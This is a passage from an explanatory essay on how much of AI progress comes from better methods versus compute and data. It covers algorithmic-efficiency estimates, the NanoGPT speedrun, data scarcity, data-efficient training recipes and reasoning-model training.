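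The 22,000-fold total is very uncertain. Over nine years, the ends of the interval correspond to gains of about 190-fold and 17 million-fold. Ho and colleagues did not directly observe even a 10,000-fold gain, because nobody in 2014 trained a language model with the compute of 2023. Their method cannot distinguish better use of data from improvements in the data itself, and it leaves out improvements made after pretraining.

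They also used Shapley values, a technique from game theory, to divide the credit for lower perplexity between scaling and methods. A factor's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. The order matters when a method works better at scale. Suppose compute grows 100-fold, and a new design is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10 on the old budget and by 30 on the new one. Together they are equivalent to 3,000 times the original compute. If the design is added first, it gets credit for a factor of 10 and compute for 300. If compute is added first, it gets credit for 100 and the design for 30. On a logarithmic scale, the design's share is 29% in the first case and 42% in the second, and its Shapley value is the average, about 36%.

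By this measure, better methods account for 41% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 LSTM, but only 7% of the improvement from a 2018 Transformer to GPT-3. Ho and colleagues found no clear sign that methods improved more slowly after 2018, so they doubt that researchers ran out of ideas. A more likely explanation is that laboratories increased compute so quickly that methods accounted for a smaller share of the improvement.

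All of this assumes that every laboratory's methods are equally good in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how differences between laboratories can distort the result. A laboratory with unusually good methods may be able to lead the field with a modest amount of data. If several laboratories do this, models trained on little data will perform surprisingly well, and a statistical fit will underestimate how much data matters.

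Underestimating how much extra data lowers the loss makes progress in methods look larger, because the calculation measures each year's improvement in methods by the extra data needed to match it. Suppose that better methods lower the loss by 4% a year. Matching that reduction takes 2.8 times as much data with the data exponent of about 0.04 that Ho and colleagues estimated, but only 12% more with the exponent of 0.37 from controlled experiments.

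Whitfill's first guess is that the estimated rate of progress is about nine times too high. If this applied to parameters as well as data, it would reduce the total from 22,000 to about 3, because the rate is in an exponent. Whitfill warns that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. But the fit underestimates progress in methods if the laboratories with the best methods also collect the most data. In simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, the fit gave 16.5% when good methods went with more data and 93% when they went with less.

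### Taking a Transformer apart

Experiments that change only the method can avoid this bias. Gundlach and colleagues built a small modern Transformer, replaced one part at a time with an older or simpler version (a procedure called ablation), and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Newer position encodings and activation functions (the nonlinear steps inside a layer) helped slightly. The choice among common learning-rate schedules hardly mattered. Normalisation and the optimizer mattered more, but each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

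Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, gives a predicted 21.7-fold gain over an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues measured only a 7.9-fold gain when they compared the complete modern Transformer with an LSTM. Some of the improvements probably solve the same problem. For example, skip connections and carefully chosen starting values can each make a deep network trainable, so a network that already has one gains less from the other. Combining the benefits reported in separate papers therefore tends to exaggerate progress.

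A gain of 7.9 exceeds the total of 3 that Whitfill's correction would imply but is far below 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues used estimates from other work for the improvements they could not test. Better datasets bring a gain of perhaps 3, and better ways of splitting text into tokens bring about 1.6. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, bring about 2. Multiplying by these gains raises the total to about 76, which is still nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000.

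The researchers looked for the missing gains at larger scales. In their experiments, the LSTM's compute disadvantage against the Transformer grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the target loss fell. The Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. The benefit of most other improvements did not grow with scale. A "retro" Transformer without the main improvements made since 2017 needed more compute than a modern one, but by about the same factor at every size. The choice between Adam and SGD also made a roughly constant difference.

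The switch from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's, which gives more of the budget to data, does save more at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues extended all these results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the compute of notable models in 2023:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
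| Everything else they included | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

Two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gains. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, perhaps because it leaves out improvements in data and tokenizers, or because the extrapolation is wrong.

The table extrapolates the measured curves over a further hundred-thousandfold increase in compute, starting from the roughly 10^17 FLOP needed to train a model with 29 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. If the difference between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the two changes would still account for most of the progress, but the figure of 352 could change a lot. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better settings might improve the LSTM results.

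If the figure is roughly right, researchers who had kept using LSTMs would have matched the Transformers of 2023 about four years later, assuming compute kept growing 4.1-fold a year. The choice of method matters much less at small scales. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, methods may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement Moore's law would bring.

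### How the choice of reference changes the rate

When a method's advantage grows with compute, its measured rate of progress depends on what one compares it with. Consider a laboratory that trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, with 4.1 times as much compute each time. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that its gain over an LSTM grows by 63% a year, while its gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at about 2. Starting from an invented gain of 100 over the LSTM, the results are:

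| Year | Compute | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over an ordinary Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 2 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 163 | 2 |
| 2 | 17 | 266 | 2 |
| 3 | 69 | 433 | 2 |

The laboratory has invented nothing since year 0, yet its methods seem to improve by 63% a year when compared with the LSTM, and not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer. Both measurements are correct, but a forecaster who applies the 63% to a Transformer's scaling law counts the benefit of extra compute twice. If the laboratory's compute stopped growing in year 3, its gain over the LSTM would stay at 433.

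This is why Gundlach and colleagues suggest that compute, more than time, may explain most of the measured progress in methods. That progress still depended on an idea, because a laboratory that spent the same money on LSTMs would have gained much less.

### A competition with fixed hardware

The NanoGPT speedrun shows more directly how people improve a method. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on a standard collection of web text as quickly as possible. They started from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2's smallest model. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 people set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

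In April 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, sorted the records by how original they were. Fairly simple changes, such as adjusting settings or adopting a new software library, accounted for a factor of 21 in the 31-fold speedup, which leaves a factor of about 1.5 for deeper ideas. Techniques imported directly from elsewhere contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ones 3.0, and ideas invented in the competition 1.6.

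These numbers may understate the importance of original ideas, because the imported techniques were once original too. Early contestants mostly applied published research. Only one of the first 20 records relied on a new invention, the Muon optimizer, which developers later used in the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. A third of the later records relied on inventions, as there was less left to copy.

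A 31-fold speedup in 22 months works out to about 6.5 times a year. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to Gundlach and colleagues' paper, instead spreads the speedup over the years since GPT-2 appeared in 2019, which gives only about 1.6 times a year. That is close to the 1.58 that Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction implies for models of about 10^18 FLOP. The competition keeps the data fixed, and including better data and better use of it might raise the rate to about 2.2. But much of the evidence for that gain comes from one benchmark, HellaSwag, and models trained on newer text may do better on it simply because that text resembles its questions.

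The speedrun also gives a rough price for ideas. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, each 1% speedup took about 16 hours of human work, worth about $2,500. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. At that rate, which is very uncertain, the 31-fold speedup cost about $860,000 in labour. The original run took six chip-hours, or about $20 at 2024 prices, so savings on that model alone can't justify the research.

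Working on small models makes sense if some of the results carry over to larger ones. A method that improved compute efficiency by 40% would save $29 million on a $100 million training run. Muon did carry over, but many other tricks may not. The competition's founder says some of them are unlikely to work at larger scales, and the overall gains were slightly greater for smaller models.

### Laboratories with fewer chips

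If good ideas could fully replace compute, laboratories short of chips should be able to keep up. US export controls have restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022, so Chinese laboratories provide a rough natural test of this.

DeepSeek supplied the best-known evidence for ideas. In its December 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3, it put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, an ordinary Transformer. DeepSeek-V3 still beat Llama on most of the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own comparison. However, Llama is only one rival, and Meta had so much compute that it had less reason to economise.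 Whitfill's argument also applies here, because a laboratory's compute partly reflects how good its methods are and what it can afford.

By late 2026, Chinese laboratories were not far behind. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) at cybersecurity tasks. It matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by a factor of only 2.2 to 2.6 in that time. The hardware gap may be much larger. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

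Better methods may have made up some of the difference, but Chinese laboratories could also copy published techniques and train on the outputs of stronger models. They could rent Nvidia chips in data centres outside China too, until the United States began requiring licences for much of this in November 2026. The short lag therefore does not show how much their own ideas made up for missing chips.

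Grok 4 is the opposite case, since xAI had plenty of compute. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, in the newsletter Transformer, reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that it lacked its rivals' improvements in methods, though this is a guess because the methods are unpublished. Whatever the reason, Grok 4's results show that having the most compute does not guarantee a clear lead.

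### Do ideas replace compute or multiply it?

From 2012 to 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, while methods became about 25 times more efficient. Hernandez and Brown multiplied these gains and concluded that effective compute, the amount that 2012 methods would have needed to get the same results, grew 7.5 million-fold.

If effective compute is efficiency times compute (f·C), a laboratory can double it by doubling either one. In this sense, ideas and compute can replace each other, and DeepSeek could use good methods to make up for having fewer chips. But each also makes the other more valuable. A method that doubles efficiency is worth another 10^23 FLOP to a laboratory that trains with 10^23, and a thousand times as much to one that trains with 10^26.

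The effect is even stronger when the gain grows with scale. In the example of the laboratory that kept buying compute, the gain grows 63% a year while compute (C) grows 4.1-fold a year, so the gain is proportional to about C^0.35. Using ten times the compute with a Transformer is then equivalent to using about 22 times the compute with an LSTM. Rich laboratories would therefore have benefited far more from the Transformer than poor ones, even though the paper was public.

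Finding ideas also takes compute. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said that laboratories need many smaller experiments to be sure of their methods before committing to a long, expensive run. A laboratory with few chips may also reject a method whose advantage appears only at larger scales. Useful ideas can still come from small experiments. Muon came from a competition that uses eight chips, but others needed far more compute to find out that it also worked in a model the size of Kimi K2.

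## Running short of text, and learning from less of it, 2022–2026

By Chinchilla's rule, a laboratory whose compute grows fivefold a year should train on about 2.2 times as much text each year. Training sets did grow at roughly that rate, but the web grows far more slowly, by 3% a year according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). A laboratory that has used all the suitable text can still train a larger model or reuse the same text, but neither helps for long unless it also changes its training method.

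The Chinchilla formula shows the first limit. Its term for limited data, B/D^β, depends only on the number of tokens, so no number of parameters can reduce it. These are the losses it predicts from the re-fitted constants, starting with Chinchilla itself:

| Parameters | Fresh tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.929 |
| 7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 1.909 |
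| Unlimited | 1.4 trillion | 1.892 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 |

The third row and the last row each use 100 times Chinchilla's compute. Spending that compute on both parameters and fresh text gives a lower loss than an infinitely large model could reach on the original text.

### How much text there is

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated how much public text written by people exists. Google's index has perhaps 250 billion pages, each with about 7,000 bytes of plain text. At four bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for uncertainty in each number, they estimated 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Including pages that search engines don't index raises the estimate to 3,100 trillion.

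Much of this text is of poor quality. Villalobos and colleagues judged from filtering experiments that 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to train on once duplicates are removed, and that training on it repeatedly could make it as useful as up to five times as much text. These adjustments gave an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens. They expected models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median, in training runs of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. That is 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4, an increase that would take just under three years at the current growth rate.

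The largest training sets with published sizes are still well below 300 trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as V3, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. But the 300 trillion figure includes the benefit of repeating text. Between 10% and 40% of the indexed web is about 50 to 200 trillion different tokens, and V4-Pro's training set may be from a sixth to two-thirds the size of that portion.

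Text ran short much earlier in some subjects and languages. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists high-quality code, mathematics, medicine and languages other than English as examples. A filtered web collection may contain only about 100 million tokens for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian.

### Reading the same text again

Researchers call one pass through a training set an epoch. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out how useful further epochs are. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that went through 44 billion tokens four times had a loss only 0.5% higher than one that went through 178 billion different tokens once. To describe their results, they replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective number of tokens:

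D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R\* is a fitted constant of about 15. The formula gives these values:

| Passes | Equivalent amount of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 times the original |
| 16 | 10.5 times |
| 40 | 14.9 times |
| Unlimited | 16 times |

Even this is too optimistic about heavy repetition, because the formula cannot predict a rise in loss. In practice, a network trained on the same text too many times starts to memorise it, and its predictions on new text get worse. Muennighoff and colleagues observed this but left it out of the formula because they expected better training settings to prevent it.

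In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured where the loss starts to rise. They trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters and compared each run on repeated text with runs on fresh text. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five passes with about 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes with 300. They predict that the best run on 500 million unique tokens has 164 million parameters, makes 5.3 passes, and takes about 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Within the range they tested, any further compute raises the loss, whether used for more parameters or more passes.

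Larger models reach this point sooner when the amount of text is fixed, because they have less text per parameter. In a separate set of runs on the same billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, also found that repetition helps larger models less. They found that repeated tokens are worth less when a model has more text per parameter, whereas Chai and Xiong found the opposite. Qin and colleagues estimated the value of a token from a fitted scaling law. Where the loss curve is nearly flat, an error of a few thousandths in the fit greatly changes that estimate, so Chai and Xiong's direct measurements seem more reliable. Both teams used small models, so we can't infer much from either result about how often a frontier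 model can reuse its text.

### Changing the recipe

Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text and assumed unlimited compute. With standard training settings, which suit plentiful data, more compute made the models worse, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then increased weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, so only parameters that the data keep reinforcing stay large. The best value for their larger models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, the loss fell steadily as models grew, even when they had 140 times as many parameters as Chinchilla's rule recommends for that amount of text.

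They also trained several networks from different random starting values and averaged their predictions (ensembling). Together, three networks of 300 million parameters each had a lower loss than the lowest loss estimated for a single network of any size. One theory is that each network learns only some of the useful features in the data, and different networks learn different ones.

| Recipe, using 200 million tokens | Loss | Text the standard recipe would need |
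|---|---|---|
| Standard, best size and number of passes | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Strong weight decay, limit for a very large network | 3.43 | 2.29 times as much |
| Ensembling as well, limit for many very large networks | 3.17 | 5.17 times as much |

The last two rows are extrapolations. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained had five networks of 1.4 billion parameters and was worth 3.75 times as much text. By a rough calculation, training it took about 10,000 times the compute that Chinchilla's rule would assign to 200 million tokens. Such an ensemble also takes a lot of compute to run, but a smaller model can keep much of its advantage through distillation. The researchers trained a single 300-million-parameter network on the real text plus text generated by an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

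Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported a larger gain in a competition that fixes the text at 100 million tokens and leaves compute almost unlimited. An ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens, a tenfold improvement in data efficiency in a few weeks.

The size of such gains depends on how good the standard recipe was. Some researchers had found that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens, beat ordinary ones when text is scarce. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, reproduced this with 100 million tokens, getting a loss of 3.60 for diffusion and 3.88 for ordinary training. With strong weight decay, the loss was 3.48 for diffusion and 3.42 for ordinary training, so most of the apparent advantage came from poor tuning of the ordinary model. Hiding some of the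 input still helped an ordinary model slightly, about as much as training it on 1.3 times the text.

These methods let a laboratory use compute in place of text, which the standard recipe could not do. But they seem to improve data efficiency only by a fixed multiple. Kim and colleagues repeated their tests with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found that loss fell with data at nearly the same rate under all three recipes, so that halving the reducible loss takes about 18 to 20 times as much text with each. If a tenfold gain carried over to the largest models, it would postpone the shortage by about two and a half years, since training sets have historically grown 2.4-fold a year. No one knows whether it would, because V4-Pro's training set is 20,000 times larger than the largest in these tests.

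### Children and language models

A child hears fewer than 100 million words by about the age of 13. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on about 26 trillion words, assuming 0.8 words per token, which is at least 260,000 times as many. The model learned far more facts, in far more languages, than any child, so the ratio does not measure how many words each would need to learn the same thing.

The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, makes the comparison fairer by limiting contestants to 100 million words. Its organisers, Warstadt and colleagues, reported that the first round's winners scored higher on its tests of grammar and language understanding than models trained on trillions of words. The best entry in 2024 was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones. The organisers also found that entries trained with more compute generally scored higher, with the same limit on text.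 A child's supply of words therefore seems to be enough for a network to learn a good deal of grammar. The tests provide much less evidence about reasoning or common sense, in which a 13-year-old is far ahead of such small models.

Some people argue that children get as much data as a language model because they also see, touch and move. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), another essay by Gwern Branwen, answers that most of this input is redundant, like the view of someone sitting in front of a screen. Blind and deaf people also often reason normally, which would be strange if the volume of sensory data were so important. Branwen also doubts that choosing informative experiences explains why children learn quickly, since they will happily watch the same video hundreds of times.

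### Did evolution supply the missing data?

Amodei suggested that evolution may have done for people much of what pretraining does for models. Sutskever gave an example that fits this in his interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but may already have recognised cars well enough at five. However, Sutskever thought evolution could not explain how well people learn mathematics and programming, and took this as a sign that people might have "just better machine learning, period".

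The size of the genome partly supports him. The genome has about three billion base pairs, which can hold at most 0.8 gigabytes. V4-Pro's training text, at four bytes a token, takes up about 130 terabytes, more than 150,000 times as much. So evolution could not have passed on anything like the contents of a training set, though it could have passed on a compact learning procedure, a few strong assumptions about the world and a sense of what is worth pursuing. But in AI terms, those are mostly methods. Evolution may explain where people's better method came from, but that does not show that more text can replace it.

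Sutskever's argument from mathematics and programming is weaker than it looks. The subjects are recent, but they draw on older abilities such as language, planning and spatial reasoning. People also learn them over years, from lessons and exercises that earlier generations chose carefully, so some of the learners' efficiency comes from good data.

If pretraining does for a model what evolution did for people, a pretrained model should learn mathematics from roughly as little material as a person does. Kim and colleagues trained Meta's already pretrained Llama 3.2 3B on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rose from 28% to 38% with ordinary settings. Smaller batches, repeated passes and an ensemble of eight models raised it to 53%, more than the 50% that ordinary training achieved with 73 billion tokens. But 4 billion tokens contain over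 30 times as many words as a 13-year-old has heard in total. Pretraining did not give this model anything like a person's ability to learn mathematics from a little instruction, which supports Sutskever's argument.

It was a small model, though, and predicting mathematical text is probably not the best way to learn to solve problems. Larger models can also learn quickly from material in their prompt. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* mentions an experiment in which models learned to translate an unfamiliar language from a grammar book, and argues that networks look roughly as sample-efficient as people in many narrow comparisons. But the gap between models and people is clearest in lasting learning, because what a model learns from its prompt does not change its parameters and is lost when the text is removed.

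Sutskever thinks the human example proves that a better method exists. But he said human neurons may do more computation than researchers believe, in which case the method might take a lot of compute to copy.

### The catapult hypothesis

Branwen's essay proposes that the better method might learn more like the brain. Today's language models are small compared with the brain, which has very roughly 100 trillion connections, against about 0.1 trillion parameters for GPT-3. They train on huge amounts of text and remember a lot of it. Branwen suggests that brains do the reverse, training an enormous network on a small, varied and heavily filtered set of experiences, with a very high learning rate. Such a learner would perform badly for most of its training and memorise little, but would eventually be "catapulted" into a solution that generalises far better.

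A simple case shows why a high learning rate might do this. Near the bottom of a valley in the loss, the loss is about ½λx², where x is the distance from the bottom and λ measures how sharply the valley curves. One step of gradient descent with learning rate r changes x to

x_new = (1 − rλ)·x

If the learning rate r multiplied by a valley's curvature λ is greater than 2, every step overshoots the bottom and ends farther from it than it began. At a learning rate of 0.1, the network therefore leaves any valley with a curvature above 20 but can settle in wider ones. If narrow valleys tend to hold memorised answers and wide ones general rules, a high learning rate will favour the general rules. Researchers disagree about how reliable that connection between width and generality is.

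This is a conjecture, and Branwen gives it a confidence rating of "unlikely". The proposed test is to train models with trillions of parameters for relatively few steps, cycling a high learning rate up and down, and then test them on arithmetic and on images designed to fool networks. The results of Kim and colleagues partly fit the idea, since very large networks did learn more from little text when trained with strong weight decay. But their larger models needed a lower learning rate, 0.001 instead of 0.003, which fits less well. Those models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about networks a thousand times larger.

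### Making and buying data

Laboratories can also use compute to write new training text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each of 164,000 web documents as an encyclopaedia article, up to 32 times. Adding these versions to the original 200 million tokens lowered a small model's loss on ordinary web text from 3.55 to 3.41, the same improvement as training on 1.48 times as much real text. The gain then levelled off. Joining all the versions of a document into one long text raised the equivalent to 1.64 times as much real text. The best approach, which split each document into pieces and inserted generated explanations of how each piece led to the next, raised it to 1.80 times.

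The gain did not come from compute alone. Llama had been trained on trillions of tokens, and some of its knowledge may have passed to the small model. People also chose the encyclopaedia style and thought of adding explanations. The team expects similar gains from a generator trained on the same data as the student, but lacked the resources to test this with enough data to make such a generator capable. Their 2025 experiments show that generated text can help even without outside knowledge. A 300-million-parameter network trained on a mixture of real text and the output of a teacher network of the same size clearly outperformed the teacher.

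Paraphrasing may help large models less than small ones. Qin and colleagues used a weaker generator with 1.7 billion parameters and found that the benefit shrank quickly as the student grew. They project that paraphrasing would be ineffective for models with 7 billion parameters or more, but their largest student had only 600 million. A better generator, or text that adds reasoning instead of rewording, might change that result.

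Developers are selective about what they generate. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes generating large numbers of examples of a model using tools, and training in both real and simulated environments. DeepSeek, by contrast, filtered mass-produced and templated pages out of V4's web text. Existing data from another field can also help. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing Python code into ordinary text could double the effective number of tokens, even for natural-language tasks.

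Laboratories can also buy data. DeepSeek lists text licensed from third parties among its sources, and laboratories pay specialists to write and check examples. Paying specialists to write enough text to replace the web would be too expensive. If an expert costs $100 an hour and writes 500 words in that time, a trillion tokens would cost $160 billion, and V4-Pro used 33 trillion. Paid work makes more sense for material that the web lacks, or that a model can use many times.

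In *More learning, less data*, Albert Gu, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, calls it an "open secret" that most work on large models now goes into data rather than architecture. He suspects this is because the models learn inefficiently, so people have to prepare the material for them. Brooks made a similar point about labelled images in 2019. A laboratory that pays for better data is still paying for human judgement about what a model should learn, and a more sample-efficient method would need less of that judgement.

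Some of that judgement goes into environments for reinforcement learning, where it can provide more training than a written example does. Sutskever told Patel that, from what he hears, every company has teams producing new environments. An expert who writes a hard problem and an automatic check of the answer supplies only a page of text, but a model can make thousands of different attempts at the problem and learn from the scores.

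## Reasoning training and the claim that the age of scaling had ended, 2024–2026

Laboratories turned to training on scored attempts in 2024, as people in the industry began to doubt that larger pretraining runs were still worth the money. Gary Marcus (2025) collected some of their remarks in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*. The investor Marc Andreessen said in November 2024 that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, soon described a debate about whether the scaling laws had hit a wall, and added that the laws were only empirical observations, like Moore's law.

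### GPT-4.5 and the apparent stall

In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which its *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) calls the company's largest model without giving a parameter count. The price suggests that it was very large. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* lists $75 per million input tokens, compared with $2 for both GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o3. Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warning that the model "won't crush benchmarks".

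OpenAI compared it with GPT-4o, an earlier general model, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| GPQA (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |

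GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all of these tests. It did much worse than o3-mini in mathematics but much better on factual knowledge. More pretraining seems to have helped most with what the model knew, while reasoning training seems to have helped most with problems that take many steps. OpenAI also credited new work on architecture and optimization, so the gains over GPT-4o did not come from scale alone.

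The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI scores GPT-4.5, the larger model, at 138 and the version of GPT-4o released nine months earlier at 129. The best models without reasoning training gained about 6 points a year, so by this measure pretraining had not stalled. But better methods gave more capability for the money. OpenAI's first full reasoning model, o1, had already reached 143 in December 2024, and in April 2025 GPT-4.1 matched GPT-4.5 for less than a thirtieth of the input price. OpenAI soon advised most users to switch to GPT-4.1 or o3.

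Marcus published his essay eight days before GPT-4.5 came out, so his main example was Grok 3. It still made mistakes in basic mathematics and spelling, although Elon Musk had said that xAI trained it with 15 times the compute of Grok 2. Marcus concluded that pure scaling had failed to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that reliable AI would probably need "genuinely new ideas". He was right about AGI, but Grok 3 scored 139 on the ECI, compared with 131 for Grok 2, so the extra compute and whatever else xAI changed did bring a substantial improvement. Marcus expected extra computing time per answer to help for a while on some problems, and noted that companies were demonstrating it mainly on mathematics and code, where they could generate large amounts of verified data.

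### What the AAAI survey asked

Many researchers shared his doubts. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey on how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reports that 76% of 475 respondents thought this "unlikely" or "very unlikely". In a summary of the survey, Teun van der Weij adds that 67% of respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies.

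Fewer than 475 people may have answered this question, because respondents chose which subjects to answer questions on. For example, only 31% answered the questions on robots and other embodied AI, and AAAI (2025) warns of self-selection among them.

The survey question's wording is also ambiguous. Live Science describes the question as about large language models, but "current AI approaches" is broader and could include reinforcement learning. Respondents who expected reasoning training to lead to AGI might have counted it as a current approach or as a new idea. A researcher who doubts that scaling will reach AGI may still expect the next tenfold increase in compute to be very useful, so the survey is little help in forecasting the next few years.

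### How reasoning models learn

Developers make a reasoning model by applying reinforcement learning to an ordinary pretrained language model. They choose problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code that must pass tests, and the model makes several attempts at each, writing out a long chain of thought before its answer. GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for its R1 model, turns each score r into an advantage:

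advantage = (r − mean) / (standard deviation)

The mean and standard deviation come from all attempts at the same problem. Training makes every token in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the model attempts a problem 16 times, scoring 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one, and gets 4 right. Each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has a 1.6% chance of at least one success in 16, so reinforcement learning depends heavily on what the model can already do after pretraining.

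Reasoning training also gets little information from each attempt. A right-or-wrong score gives at most one bit, even if the attempt is 10,000 tokens long, whereas pretraining checks the model's prediction at every token.

The first results still took little compute compared with pretraining. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts this at 3.75% of the compute for pretraining. R1 itself, which had some further training, scored 140 on the ECI. DeepSeek-V3, which shares its pretrained base, had scored 133 less than a month before. At the usual pace for models without reasoning training, that improvement would have taken more than a year.

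### Paying for accuracy with longer answers

Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer. A Transformer does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic per token, so a model that has to answer immediately can do little calculation first. If it writes down intermediate steps, it can use each one in the next, check its results and abandon approaches that fail.

OpenAI's launch charts for o1 plotted accuracy on the AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, against compute. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Toby Ord read from these charts that accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much inference compute (compute spent on answering), and from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning.

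Ord had also compared an early reasoning model with its base model. Reasoning training helped somewhat even when the two models' chains of thought were the same length, but most of the gain came from chains about 30 times as long. The training added perhaps 1% to the developer's training costs, but the longer chains made each answer at the higher level of performance cost 30 times as much.

Comparing GPT-4o with o3 shows how much reasoning training and longer answers can together improve a model. The two had similar pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 129 on the ECI and o3 scored 147. A forecast based only on pretraining loss would have missed almost all of this gain. At the usual pace without reasoning training, a gain of 18 points would have taken about three years, but o3 came out eleven months after GPT-4o.

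### Ceilings that more training cannot raise

Developers had long been able to predict the results of pretraining from smaller runs, but they had no comparable method for reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to develop one. In most of their experiments, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems, going through the set repeatedly. They then measured how often it solved 1,000 other problems from the same collection. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

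R = R_0 + (R_max − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^b)

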